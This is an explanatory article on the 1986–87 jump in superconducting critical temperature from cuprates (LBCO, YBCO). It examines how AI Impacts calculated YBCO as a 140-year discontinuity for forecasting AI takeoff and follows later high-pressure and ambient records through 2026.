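# The 1986–87 jump in superconducting temperature as a case of discontinuous progress

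## What happened to the superconducting temperature record in 1986 and 1987?

Superconductivity is a state in which a material carries electric current without resistance and expels magnetic fields from its interior. A superconductor enters this state only below its critical temperature, which physicists state in kelvin (K). One kelvin is the same size as one degree Celsius, but the scale starts at absolute zero, −273 °C, so a warm room is at about 295 K. In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found the effect in mercury at 4.2 K. Over the next 75 years the highest known critical temperature rose only to about 23 K. Then, in the twelve months from January 1986, physicists working with a family of copper-oxide ceramics, the cuprates, raised it to 93 K.

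Much of the practical interest was in the record passing 77 K, the boiling point of nitrogen. Superconductors need a coolant, and until 1986 that was in practice liquid helium, which boils at 4.2 K. Helium is expensive, and a magnet or cable uses a lot of it because it absorbs very little heat as it evaporates. Müller and Bednorz (1987), in *High-temperature superconductivity*, wrote that liquid hydrogen, neon and nitrogen can absorb up to 100 times as much heat as helium and are much cheaper.

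Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence also use the episode as a data point. They disagree about whether AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, will be gradual or abrupt. The research group AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), argues that a single party could gain a decisive advantage more easily if progress jumped. To get a baseline for how often technologies jump, the group collected past cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It measures each jump, which it calls a discontinuity, by how many years ahead of the earlier trend the advance came. By that measure, the step to 93 K was 140 years ahead. Discover magazine reported that superconductors and nuclear weapons were the first two large cases on the group's list.

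### Seventy-five years of slow gains

These were the main record-holders up to 1988:

| Year | Material | Critical temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K |
| 1930 | Niobium | about 9 K |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride (NbN) | 16 K |
| 1973 | Niobium–germanium (Nb3Ge) | about 23 K |
| 1986 | Lanthanum barium copper oxide (LBCO) | about 35 K |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO) | 93 K |
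| 1988 | A bismuth cuprate | 105 K |
| 1988 | A thallium cuprate | about 125 K |

Smaller steps came in between. In 1952 George Hardy and John Hulm found a vanadium–silicon compound with a critical temperature of 17 K, and compounds of the same crystal type, called A15, held the record from then until 1986. In 1973 John Gavaler at Westinghouse reached 23.2 K in thin films of Nb3Ge, a record that stood for 13 years. Khurana (1987), in *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen*, quotes Gavaler's colleague Alex Braginsky, who within a few years was "quite sure" that A15 compounds could be improved little further.

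Müller and Bednorz drew a straight line through the records from 1911 to 1973 and extended it to 30 K in 1990. Someone using that line in 1985 would have expected the record to rise by perhaps 7 K by the end of the decade, while someone who looked only at the years since 1973 would have expected no increase.

### Bednorz and Müller turn to oxides

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller worked at IBM's laboratory in Rüschlikon, near Zurich, where researchers had studied insulating oxides for two decades. Neither was directly involved in efforts to break the temperature record. Bednorz and Müller explain in their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-type oxides* (1987), that the lack of any rise in the record after 1973 convinced them that metal compounds were not worth pursuing further.

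Oxides were an unlikely alternative, since most of them do not conduct electricity. But a few superconduct, and two of these, a lithium–titanium oxide from 1973 and a barium–lead–bismuth oxide from 1975, did so at up to 13 K with far fewer mobile electrons than a normal metal has. On the accepted theory, the critical temperature depends on how many electrons are available and how strongly they interact with the vibrations of the crystal, so with so few electrons the interaction had to be strong. Bednorz and Müller looked for oxides in which it would be even stronger. They chose ones containing nickel or copper because certain ions of these metals distort the crystal around them (the Jahn–Teller effect), and an electron that carries such a distortion with it is tightly coupled to the lattice.

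Bednorz and Müller began in late summer 1983 with lanthanum nickel oxide. They spent two years substituting aluminium for nickel and yttrium for lanthanum without finding a superconductor, and started to wonder whether the kind of material they were looking for existed. Late in 1985 Bednorz read an article by the French chemists Michel, Er-Rakho and Raveau, who had made a barium–lanthanum–copper oxide with catalysis in mind and had measured its conductivity only down to −100 °C. He prepared a series of samples within a day, but a visit from IBM's director of research and then a long holiday delayed the measurements until mid-January 1986. When he cooled one of the samples, its resistance fell, rose again, and then dropped by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, the pair had raised the temperature at which the drop began to 35 K by varying the composition and heat treatment.

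They had some luck. The compound they had meant to copy from the French group does not superconduct, but their own wet-chemical method produced a mixture containing one that does: lanthanum copper oxide with barium in place of some of the lanthanum, or LBCO.

They submitted the result in April with a title that began with "Possible". A fall in resistance can have other causes, and the field had already seen many reports of high-temperature superconductors that nobody could reproduce. A firmer test is whether the material expels a magnetic field, as a true superconductor does, but they had no working magnetometer until September. LBCO passed that test in the autumn. Their first paper had just come out by then, and other scientists had cited it only once by the end of the year, according to The Scientist's *Early Citations Mark 1987 Nobel* (1987).

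Some accounts give LBCO's critical temperature as 30 K and others as 35 K. In an ideal superconductor, resistance vanishes at one temperature, but these early samples were mixtures of grains and phases, and their resistance fell over many degrees. The onset is the temperature at which resistance first departs from its normal trend as the sample cools. Resistance reaches zero at a lower temperature, sometimes much lower. In the April paper, Bednorz and Müller reported an onset near 30 K, and in later accounts they gave 35 K for the best samples. In early December 1986, a purer sample at the University of Tokyo reached zero resistance at 23 K, which only equalled the old record. But that record, Gavaler's 23.2 K, was also an onset, so it can be compared directly with the 35 K figure.

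### From 35 K to 93 K

The Tokyo group, under Shoji Tanaka, confirmed the discovery in November 1986. On 4 December, at a materials conference in Boston, Paul Chu of the University of Houston showed supporting data at the end of a talk about a different oxide, and Koichi Kitazawa of Tokyo told the same audience that his group also had magnetic evidence. Work then accelerated, and before the new year, groups in Tokyo, in Beijing and at Bell Labs had each replaced the barium with strontium and reached transition temperatures of up to 40 K. Chu's group compressed LBCO to about 12,000 times atmospheric pressure and saw the onset of superconductivity rise to 52 K.

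Squeezing the crystal had raised its critical temperature, which suggested that smaller atoms inside it might have a similar effect. Yttrium is chemically similar to lanthanum but has a smaller ion. On 27 January 1987 Chu's collaborator Maw-Kuen Wu, with the graduate students Jim Ashburn and C. J. Torng, tested an yttrium–barium–copper oxide at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System*, Riordon's 2003 retrospective, which borrows the original paper's title, describes the laboratory as poorly equipped for the discovery. Low-temperature thermometers were then seldom calibrated above 25 K, so the group replaced the liquid helium with liquid nitrogen, and at 77 K the sample was superconducting. A second sample behaved the same way, but Chu still worried that the result might be an artifact and end his career.

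Wu, Ashburn and colleagues (1987) reported a transition between 80 and 93 K at ordinary pressure, where 93 K is again the onset. Their sample was a greenish mixture, but within days of learning its ingredients, several laboratories had isolated the black superconducting compound in it, YBa2Cu3O7 or YBCO. In pure YBCO the transition is complete at 92 K, so whether the record is defined by the onset or the completion of the transition makes little difference here, unlike for LBCO.

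Chu kept the ingredients secret on the advice of a patent attorney. The US National Science Foundation announced the result on 16 February without naming them, and the paper appeared on 2 March. The ingredients leaked in between. On 25 February the *People's Daily* in China reported superconductivity in an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper (YBCO). The same day, researchers at Bell Communications Research measured the resistance of five yttrium samples they had made on 3 January. Their magnetic tests had suggested that the samples were probably not superconducting, but two showed a transition at 91 K. The researchers retested the samples only because they had heard the news, so the episode doesn't prove that someone else would have found YBCO within weeks. But a second laboratory had already made the material before Wu's group tested theirs.

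When the American Physical Society met in New York in March, only one of its 3,080 contributed abstracts concerned LBCO, because hardly anyone had been working on it when the programme closed. The organisers added an evening session on 18 March. It filled 1,140 seats within minutes, with hundreds more people standing, and ran until 3:15 a.m. Michael Schluter of Bell Labs called it "a Woodstock for physics". Speakers reported superconductivity above 90 K in a series of compounds in which other elements replaced yttrium. Several groups had also seen sharp drops in resistance near 240 K, and Chu thought superconductivity at that temperature might follow soon, but it did not. The bismuth cuprate, at 105 K, and the thallium cuprate, at about 125 K, followed in early 1988.

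AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* conflates the discoveries of LBCO and YBCO. Its background section says that researchers in 1986 discovered "a new class of ceramics known as YBCO superconductors", but the class is the cuprates. LBCO, the first superconducting cuprate, was discovered in 1986, and YBCO followed a year later. The table of discontinuities on the same page lists the two separately, with 26 years for LBCO and 140 for YBCO. Conflating them makes the jump to 93 K look more sudden than it was, because physicists already had LBCO to work from. AI Impacts also dates the bismuth compound to 1987. Rowell (1991), in *High-Temperature Superconductivity*, remarked that one can date superconductivity in the oxides to 1964, 1986 or 1987, depending on whether one means the first at any temperature, above 20 K or above 77 K.

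### Had theory set a ceiling near 30 K?

AI Impacts also writes that theory at the time "apparently predicted" an upper limit of 30 K, citing a University of Cambridge teaching page. If that were right, the cuprates would have contradicted the theory as well as broken the trend in record temperatures. Physics World's *Temperatures rising* more carefully describes the limit as a common interpretation of the theory.

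The theory in question is BCS, after John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, who published it in 1957. An electron moving through a metal pulls the positive ions slightly towards it, and this ripple in the lattice attracts a second electron. The two form a pair, and the paired electrons flow together without resistance. For weak attraction the critical temperature Tc follows from

k·Tc = 1.13 · ħω · exp(−1/λ)

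where ω is a typical frequency of the lattice vibrations, λ is the strength of the coupling between electrons and vibrations, and k and ħ are constants of nature. Nothing in the formula stops at 30 K. Take vibrations with an energy equivalent to 300 K: λ = 0.3 gives about 12 K, and λ = 0.5 gives about 46 K. The trouble is that the formula fails when the coupling gets strong, so one can't simply keep turning λ up.

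In 1968 William McMillan of Bell Labs worked out a version for stronger coupling and used it to estimate maximum temperatures. In his argument, a stiffer lattice vibrates faster, which raises Tc, but it also responds less to a passing electron, which lowers Tc. Within one class of materials, λ is roughly C/ω², where C is a constant. If the repulsion between electrons is ignored, McMillan's equation makes Tc proportional to ω·exp(−(1+λ)/λ). Substituting λ = C/ω² turns the exponent into −(1 + ω²/C), so Tc peaks at ω² = C/2, where λ = 2.

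The peak lies at a different temperature for each class of material. Zheng and Zheng (2020), in *Notes on superconducting hydrides*, list McMillan's values as 9.2 K for lead alloys, 22 K for niobium, 28 K for niobium–tin and 40 K for vanadium–silicon. He never gave 30 K, and he did not rule out higher temperatures in other classes. Pickett and Eremets (2020), in a reply under the same title, object that McMillan derived his equation for λ up to about 1 but still extrapolated from it. Both points seem right. In any case, eleven years before LBCO, Allen and Dynes (1975) showed in *Transition temperature of strong-coupled superconductors reanalyzed* that the peak at λ = 2 is spurious. In the full theory, Tc keeps rising with the square root of λ at very strong coupling.

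In 1972, Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson proposed a second, lower ceiling. *Dielectricity and hard phonons* (Weger and Birman, 2002) retraces the argument. Cohen and Anderson treated the metal as a uniform gas of electrons and found that the crystal could be stable only if the attraction between electrons did not exceed their bare repulsion, which limited the critical temperature to about 10 K. Compounds with critical temperatures near 20 K already existed, so this could not be a general limit. They knew that real metals are not uniform and that the fields close to the ions are stronger than average, but they expected very strong local fields to lock the electrons into chemical bonds and prevent superconductivity. Vitaly Ginzburg's group in Moscow disputed the stability condition. It assumes that the static dielectric function, which describes how a material screens electric charge, cannot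 be negative. The function can be negative at short distances, and Maksimov and Dolgov later proved that it must be in most conventional metals.

Other dissenters looked for something besides lattice vibrations to bind the pairs. Ginzburg and, independently, William Little at Stanford had proposed that excitations of other electrons might bind them. In 1973 David Allender, James Bray and Bardeen (the B in BCS) suggested that a sandwich of metal and semiconductor could superconduct this way at about 70 K. Neither this proposal nor 25 years of work by Ginzburg's group produced the hoped-for material.

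So theory had set no firm ceiling, but Sadovskii (2025) writes in *Very strong coupling limit of Eliashberg-McMillan theory* that by 1986 physicists commonly expected a maximum of 30–40 K. Chu told Riordon that most of the field thought superconductivity above 30 K was impossible because the lattice would become unstable, and that his own high-pressure experiments had led him to doubt this. Experience probably shaped expectations as much as theory did. Bernd Matthias, who had spent decades hunting for new superconductors, once told McKelvey that 40 K was unlikely in their lifetimes and perhaps not far from the ultimate limit (*Understanding Superconductivity*). His rules for where to search excluded oxides, according to *The route to high temperature superconductivity in transition metal oxides* (Bussmann-Holder and Müller, 2010). Yet Chu remembers Matthias agreeing, shortly before he died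 in 1980, that the future lay in oxides of roughly the right crystal type. These are all recollections, and people's memories of what they expected are not the best evidence.

A few physicists were thinking in the right direction before the jump, but the proposals that gave high temperatures, such as Bardeen's 70 K, concerned other materials. Bednorz and Müller chose copper because of an idea about electrons and lattice distortions whose role in the cuprates physicists still dispute. The second step, announced from Houston and Huntsville, was easier to foresee. On 3 February 1987, before that announcement, Khurana asked Anderson how high the critical temperature might go in the new oxides. Anderson, who was associated with the 10 K ceiling, said that 100 K was perhaps realistic.

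## How did AI Impacts get 140 years, and how firm is the figure?

The figure rests on three records: mercury in 1911, LBCO in 1986 and YBCO in 1987. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure used for every technology in the collection. A researcher picks a metric, here the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, and lists the successive records. For each record, the researcher then extrapolates from the earlier ones. This requires judging the shape of the trend, normally a straight line or an exponential curve, and where it starts, which need not be at the first record.

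The rest is arithmetic. The previous rate is the average yearly progress between the starting record and the last record before the new one. Only these two end points count, because AI Impacts does not fit a line through the points in between. For a straight line, the size of the discontinuity is then

(new record − last record) / previous rate − years since the last record

The subtraction matters after a long standstill. If a record stands for a century and then rises by exactly the amount expected over that century, the discontinuity is zero.

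AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is 100 years or more. But a jump can be large by this measure without being very surprising, because a few scattered records don't support any particular extrapolation. So a researcher also judged, without a formula, whether each new record clearly departed from an established trend, and the group calls those that did robust.

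### The calculation for YBCO

AI Impacts took its temperatures from a chart in the Cambridge teaching material and checked most of them against other sources. The group's summary spreadsheet has mercury at 4.15 K in late 1910 (a few months too early, which makes no real difference) and LBCO at 35 K at the start of 1986, 75.18 years later. The previous rate for YBCO is therefore

(35 − 4.15) / 75.18 = 0.41 K a year

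YBCO raised the record from 35 K to 93 K. A straight line through mercury and LBCO rises 0.41 K a year, so at that rate those 58 K would have taken 141 years, until 2127. YBCO came one year after LBCO, so it was 140 years ahead of that line.

AI Impacts found three other discontinuities in the same series. The fifth column of the table below shows the group's published results. The rates and the exponential figures are recalculated from the spreadsheet's inputs.

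| Material | Previous rate (K a year) | Gain (K) | Years since last record | Discontinuity, straight line (years) | Discontinuity, exponential (years) | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niobium nitride, 1941 | 0.27 | 6.7 | 11 | 14 | 2 | No |
| LBCO, 1986 | 0.30 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 26 | 2 | No |
| YBCO, 1987 | 0.41 | 58 | 1 | 140 | 33 | Yes |
| Bismuth cuprate | 1.17 | 12 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | No |

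LBCO raised the record by 11.8 K, equal to 39 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had not changed for almost 13 years, so subtracting that time means LBCO came 26 years early.

### Why only YBCO counts as robust

Katja Grace, who led the write-up, made the judgements of robustness. According to the spreadsheet, the trend before niobium nitride was short and unclear, with only three earlier records. Grace (2020) rejects LBCO in *Discontinuous progress in history* because the trend before it "wasn't all that even". She thinks LBCO was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons, not because its temperature was so far above the trend.

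It is debatable whether LBCO's 35 K was a discontinuity by itself, but Grace's caution seems reasonable. A straight line from mercury through the 1973 record gives 27 K for January 1986, 8 K below LBCO. However, the step from niobium to niobium nitride had been nearly 7 K, and an exponential curve through the same two end points as the line gives 33 K for 1986, only about 2 K below LBCO. Müller and Bednorz, who drew their own line, wrote that the record had exceeded expectations "by far" by the end of 1986, before anyone had made an yttrium superconductor. But they were comparing their line with about 40 K, which other groups had reached by then with strontium in place of barium.

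The straight line through mercury and LBCO gives 35.4 K for January 1987, and the exponential curve gives 36 K. The earlier records lie within about 7 K of both trends, but YBCO was 57 K above them.

According to the spreadsheet, the bismuth cuprate failed because it came second after a big jump. It probably shouldn't be in the table. AI Impacts describes its model as two straight lines, one up to LBCO in 1986 and another from 1986 onwards, but the trend the summary spreadsheet uses for the bismuth cuprate still starts with mercury in 1911. Under the group's general method, too, a researcher should normally start a new, faster trend at the third point after two discontinuities in a row, as LBCO and YBCO were. A trend that starts in 1986 has a previous rate of 58 K a year, so the bismuth cuprate's 12 K gain is two and a half months of progress, less than the time that had passed since YBCO.

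Even with the 1911 start, the bismuth cuprate reaches ten years only by rounding. The spreadsheet's blended figures place it about half a year after YBCO, which gives 9.7 years. But according to Physics Today (1988), the first news of the compound came on 22 January 1988, about a year after YBCO. That date gives 9.3 years, which rounds to nine and misses the ten-year threshold.

None of this affects the 140-year figure. The second period has only one record before YBCO, so the previous rate of progress has to come from the first period.

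### Straight line or exponential curve?

The choice of a straight line matters far more. An exponential trend rises by a constant percentage each year instead of a constant number of degrees. Percentages make sense for temperatures in kelvin because the scale starts at a true zero. From mercury to LBCO, the record rose by a factor of 8.4, or 2.9% a year on average. With natural logarithms (ln), the calculation for YBCO becomes

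ln(93/35) / [ln(35/4.15) / 75.18] − 1 = 33 years

On this curve, the expected date for reaching 93 K would have been 2020 rather than 2127. YBCO would then be a moderate discontinuity, not one of the ten large ones AI Impacts counted.

AI Impacts' published figure of 140 years uses only the straight-line trend. The group's spreadsheet also gives an exponential curve a weight of 0.35 for YBCO and lists two weighted averages of the straight-line and exponential results. The arithmetic mean is 103 years (0.65 × 140 + 0.35 × 33), just above the threshold for a large discontinuity, and the geometric mean is 85 years, below it.

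A straight line fit the records available in 1985 better than an exponential curve did. A line from mercury to the 1973 record passes within 1 K of niobium in 1930 and the vanadium–silicon compound in 1952, and within 3 K of niobium nitride in 1941. An exponential curve through the same end points is too low for all three, by 4 K on average. Progress had not been speeding up, and the largest single step was niobium nitride's in 1941.

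LBCO made it less clear whether a straight line or an exponential curve fit the earlier records better. With 35 K in 1986 as the end point, the straight line is almost 7 K too high for the 1973 record, while the exponential curve is only 1 K too high. The curve still fits the 1940s badly, and across the five records between the end points, both miss by a little over 3 K on average. In the spreadsheet, the weight on the exponential curve rises from 0.2 for LBCO to 0.35 for YBCO, which seems sensible.

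AI Impacts leans towards exponential curves in ambiguous cases, and by January 1987 this case was arguably ambiguous. Someone following the group's written method could therefore publish a figure of 33 years instead of 140.

The straight line still seems the better choice, for a different reason. LBCO was the only evidence that the trend was bending upwards, and it was the first cuprate. An exponential curve fitted to data that include LBCO makes YBCO less surprising, but only because it treats the first half of the jump as part of the earlier trend. A physicist who had never heard of cuprates would have drawn a straight line, as Müller and Bednorz did.

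Grace gives the *Great Eastern* as another case on the list where the result depends on the choice of curve. This steamship of 1858 was about five times as heavy as any before it, and by the usual method it was some 400 years ahead of its time. But the sizes of British warships, which she used as the earlier trend, seemed closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a definite date. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

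### One jump or several?

AI Impacts also includes LBCO's gain in the past rate of progress it uses for YBCO, 0.41 K a year. The rate up to 1973 was 0.30 K a year, and at that rate YBCO's 58 K gain would be a discontinuity of 189 years. Including LBCO therefore makes YBCO look less extreme, even though LBCO came only a year earlier and belongs to the same family of materials.

One could instead count LBCO and YBCO as a single jump from the 1973 record. The gain is then 69.8 K, or 229 years of progress at the earlier rate. Nearly 14 years had passed since 1973, so the discontinuity is about 215 years if the earlier trend is linear. If the trend is exponential, it is 37 years. One argument for this approach is that a physicist who had seen LBCO in 1986 knew where to look next. But AI Impacts wants to know how large single advances can be, and YBCO was a separate discovery by different people.

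But anyone who separates the steps should separate all of them. Grace mentions seeing a chart with another record between LBCO and YBCO. A chart by the German physics site Welt der Physik (2015) also shows this record, set by the strontium compound that reached 40 K. If that is the last record before YBCO, the discontinuity shrinks to 112 years. Müller and Bednorz credit the Beijing group with an onset at 46 K, and starting from there gives 85 years, which is no longer large.

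One can also include the 52 K that Chu's group saw in compressed LBCO, though it seems natural to compare only materials at ordinary pressure. AI Impacts defines its metric as the maximum for any material, with no condition on pressure, and its own extended chart includes a hydrogen sulfide that superconducts only when strongly compressed. With 52 K as the previous record, YBCO was 65 years early.

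The table collects these variants, along with two others. Apart from the 140 years, all the figures are recalculations.

| What changes | Straight line (years) | Exponential (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the published inputs | 140 | 33 |
| The trend starts with niobium in 1930 | 125 | 40 |
| LBCO at 30 K instead of 35 K | 182 | 42 |
| Last record: 40 K, with strontium | 112 | 28 |
| Last record: 46 K, Beijing | 85 | 22 |
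| Last record: 52 K, under pressure | 65 | 17 |
| LBCO and YBCO as one jump from 1973 | 215 | 37 |

The lower figures come from dividing the same rise among more records. Each record accounts for part of the gain and also raises the previous rate for the next one. This inevitably happens when a field is setting records every few weeks. A thorough list of records therefore makes the last jump look smaller than a short list like AI Impacts' does.

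### How much do the temperatures themselves matter?

Sources disagree about many of the records, partly because some give the onset of the transition and others its midpoint. *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen* explains that the midpoint is the temperature at which the resistance has fallen to half the value expected from its behaviour at higher temperatures, and that in the early cuprates it was usually much lower than the onset. The 30 K in the table is the onset that Bednorz and Müller gave in their first paper. Using it raises YBCO's jump to 182 years and lowers LBCO's to 9.6 years, so LBCO would miss the ten-year threshold even with a straight-line trend.

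There is similar uncertainty about niobium–germanium. *Record superconductor at 22.3 K* (Cohn, 1973) reported a transition almost a degree below the 23.2 K that AI Impacts uses. The lower value would raise LBCO's discontinuity from 26 to 31 years. It would not change YBCO's, because the 1973 record lies between the two end points and is not used in the calculation. The same is true of every record from lead to niobium–germanium, so the 140-year figure depends only on the values entered for mercury, LBCO and YBCO.

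Grace calls much of the data, across all the case studies, at least somewhat unreliable, and says that the methods involve many judgements. She would not be surprised if closer work changed one or two of the ten large, robust cases, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. She notes that sources on superconductors differ over temperatures and even chemical names, but doubts that this affects the conclusion that there was a large discontinuity from around 30 K to around 90 K.

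That is right if it refers to the whole climb, at least when the trend is a straight line. It is less secure for YBCO alone, because the records she skips are the ones that can bring the figure below 100 years. Replacing the straight line with a curve changes the result more than any plausible correction to a temperature.

### What holds under every choice

YBCO came more than ten years early in every variant, from 17 years to 215 when it is counted as one jump with LBCO, so it is at least a moderate discontinuity. Whether it is a large one depends on assuming a straight-line trend and, even then, on which record is taken as the previous one. The 140 years is a fair central figure for someone who accepts both of AI Impacts' choices, but it is less precise than its three digits imply.

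The judgement that YBCO was a robust discontinuity is better supported than the judgement that it was a large one. Even if one starts from 52 K, YBCO was some 40 K above any extrapolation. The other three discontinuities are not robust, because each shrinks to about two years with an exponential curve.

The size of the whole climb can be measured without extrapolation. Even in ratios, which make the jump look smallest, the record temperature quadrupled in the year to January 1987, after growing less than sixfold in the previous 75 years.

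## What followed the jump?

AI Impacts associates YBCO with lasting faster progress as well as a jump. By its figures, the record temperature rose by 0.41 K a year before YBCO and by 5.7 K a year afterwards, fourteen times as fast. But the faster rate depends on materials under very high pressure. The record at normal pressure did not change for almost 33 years, until March 2026.

### Where the 5.7 K a year comes from

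AI Impacts starts the second trend in 1986 and ends it at "our last data point", which it doesn't name. Its chart runs to 2015 and includes a hydrogen sulfide that superconducts at 203 K. The rise from 35 K at the start of 1986 to 203 K in mid-2015 is 168 K in 29.5 years, or 5.7 K a year. The other obvious end points don't fit, because the normal-pressure record of 1993 gives about 13 K a year and the high-pressure record of 1994 gives about 16. So the end point is very probably hydrogen sulfide, though the match doesn't prove it.

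If so, the figure is a poor measure of the progress the cuprates started. It includes the jump itself, because the 58 K that YBCO added falls inside the second period. Starting from YBCO lowers the rate to 3.9 K a year. Hydrogen sulfide also isn't a cuprate. It needs a pressure of about 155 gigapascals (GPa), or 1.5 million atmospheres, and physicists class it as a conventional superconductor, the kind that BCS theory describes.

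These are the main records since 1988, with the pressure each one needs:

| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Mercury cuprate | 133 K | Normal |
| 1994 | Mercury cuprate | 164 K | 31 GPa |
| 2015 | Hydrogen sulfide | 203 K | about 155 GPa |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | 250–260 K | 180–190 GPa |
| 2025 | Lanthanum–scandium hydride | 298 K | 260 GPa |
| 2026 | Mercury cuprate, after pressure quenching | 151 K | Normal |

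### The plateau at normal pressure

The 133 K record of 1993 lasted until 2026, when *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues) reported 151 K in the same compound. Paul Chu, who had announced YBCO 39 years earlier, led the work with Liangzi Deng.

The record rose 18 K in just under 33 years, or 0.55 K a year. That is faster than the 0.30 K a year of 1911–1973, but a tenth of AI Impacts' later rate. Even 0.55 K a year overstates the pace for most of the period, because all of the gain came at the very end. In February 2026 the same calculation would have given zero since 1993, and 0.2 K a year since the thallium cuprate of 1988. YBCO had added 58 K to the record in a single year. The next 58 K took 39 years, and 32 K of that came in the first year or so.

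The new record builds on an old observation that the mercury cuprate superconducts above 150 K when squeezed to 10 GPa. Normally the gain disappears when the pressure is released. Deng and colleagues squeezed small crystals between two diamonds, cooled them to 4.2 K and then quickly loosened the screws. At that temperature the atoms have very little energy to rearrange, so part of the squeezed state survives. This state is metastable, meaning that a more stable one exists but an energy barrier keeps the material from reaching it. In *The creation and Retention at ambient of the metastable superconducting state*, Chu (2026) explains the method using diamond, a familiar metastable material.

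The temperature at release makes a large difference. A crystal released at 77 K kept a critical temperature of only 139 K, while the four experiments at 4.2 K gave 147 to 151 K. X-ray diffraction showed broader peaks but no change in crystal structure, so the team suspects that strain and defects preserve the state.

The record came from crystals about a tenth of a millimetre across. One of them kept its improved state for three days in liquid nitrogen, but heating above 200 K degrades that state. Another showed a drop in resistance at 172 K, which the team has never managed to reproduce.

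The 151 K is also an onset, measured inside the diamond cell after the pressure was released. In a crystal with an onset at 147 K, resistance did not fall by half until 140 K. After the team took that crystal out of the cell, magnetic measurements also put its transition near 140 K, though it may have lost some of the effect by warming up during the transfer. The record for a sample that can be taken out and handled is therefore arguably about 140 K, 7 K above the 1993 figure.

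### Room temperature, at 2.6 million atmospheres

The high-pressure record also stood still for two decades, between the mercury cuprate and hydrogen sulfide, and then rose by 95 K in ten years. All the record-holders since 2015 are hydrides, compounds rich in hydrogen. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so its atoms vibrate fast, which in BCS theory raises the critical temperature.

Theorists had predicted the two latest record-holders before anyone made them, whereas nobody had a comparable forecast for LBCO or YBCO. *Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces lanthanum hydride to calculations published in 2017, two years before the experiments. The prediction of the lanthanum–scandium compound came in 2024, and the experiment followed in 2025.

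*Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 experiment, in which the team used a laser to heat a lanthanum–scandium alloy and a source of hydrogen at about 260 GPa. Resistance began to drop between 271 and 298 K, depending on the sample, and reached zero in two of the pressure cells. A 9-tesla magnetic field lowered the transition temperature by 11 K, as expected of a superconductor. But the samples were only 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre wide, too small for the team to check whether they expelled a magnetic field. The paper by Wang and colleagues does not independently confirm the result, because it is theoretical and comes from the same group at Jilin University.

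Such claims call for some caution. Chu's list of records includes a carbon–sulfur hydride at 287 K and a lutetium hydride at 294 K, but *Nature* has retracted both papers, according to the references in *Direct Validation of Superconductivity through Contact-Free Detection of Persistent Supercurrents* (2026). In August 2026, *High-Temperature Superconductivity of the Fe-Se-H compound* claimed superconductivity at 295 K and normal pressure in an iron–selenium–hydrogen powder. The evidence is microwave absorption, and without zero resistance or confirmation by a second laboratory, the claim doesn't belong in a table of records.

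A more credible result from the same month also concerns the cuprates. In *Evidence for superconductivity at 190 K in a pressure-overdoped cuprate*, Mark, Do and colleagues (2026) squeezed a bismuth cuprate, which superconducts at 109 K at normal pressure, to 60 GPa. Its critical temperature rose to 190 K, above the old cuprate maximum of 164 K, and three magnetic methods gave consistent results where they overlapped. The rise appeared only when the pressure was nearly even on all sides. Under less even pressure, the critical temperature stopped rising, which could explain why earlier experiments disagreed.

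If one adds the high-pressure records to AI Impacts' second trend, which starts in 1986, none of the hydrides is a discontinuity of even ten years by the group's own method. Lanthanum hydride was four to seven years early, depending on which of its reported temperatures one uses. The lanthanum–scandium compound was within about a year of the trend, and hydrogen sulfide was almost two decades late. These figures are recalculations, and they depend as much on the steepness of the new trend as on the hydrides.

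### Has the old trend caught up?

The table shows how far the record at normal pressure remains ahead of the pre-cuprate trend. It extends the two curves that pass through mercury in 1911 and niobium–germanium in 1973, and gives the number of years each curve would take to reach the record standing at the time. All the figures are recalculated, and those for the straight line are rounded.

| Date | Record | Lead over straight line (years) | Lead over exponential (years) |
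|---|---|---|---|
| January 1987 | 93 K | 215 | 37 |
| Early 1988 | 125 K | 320 | 46 |
| Mid-1993 | 133 K | 340 | 43 |
| February 2026 | 133 K | 310 | 11 |
| March 2026 | 151 K | 365 | 15 |

By March 2026 the straight line had reached only 39 K. Judged against that line, the cuprates raised the record to a level that the old rate of progress would not have reached for centuries, and their lead has grown since 1987. The exponential curve had reached 99 K. It passed YBCO's 93 K in late 2023, and it will overtake the current record of 151 K in 2041 if that record stands. Judged against the curve, the cuprates brought forward about four decades of progress, but the field then made no progress for most of that time.

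The straight line fitted the data before 1986 better, so the first reading is better supported. But later discoveries outside the cuprates suggest that it underestimates how fast temperatures would have risen without them. Magnesium diboride, a simple metallic compound, was found in 2001 to superconduct at 39 K, and an iron arsenide reached about 55 K in 2008. Both temperatures fall between the straight line's values for those years (32 K and 34 K) and the exponential curve's (50 K and 61 K). The comparison is imperfect because the cuprates brought people, money and ideas into the field, and some of that probably helped with the iron compounds. Still, superconductors would probably have reached 93 K before the 2200s even without the cuprates.

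AI Impacts measures a discontinuity only against earlier records, so its size doesn't depend on whether the record then keeps climbing, stops, or stays flat until the old trend catches up. That is reasonable for a measure of surprise, but readers could easily take "140 years of progress at once" to mean that the field stayed 140 years ahead. They may also wrongly conclude from the 5.7 K a year that YBCO began a steep new trend. For cuprates at normal pressure, the steep rise lasted from 1986 to 1988, with one more step in 1993.

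### What became of the promised uses

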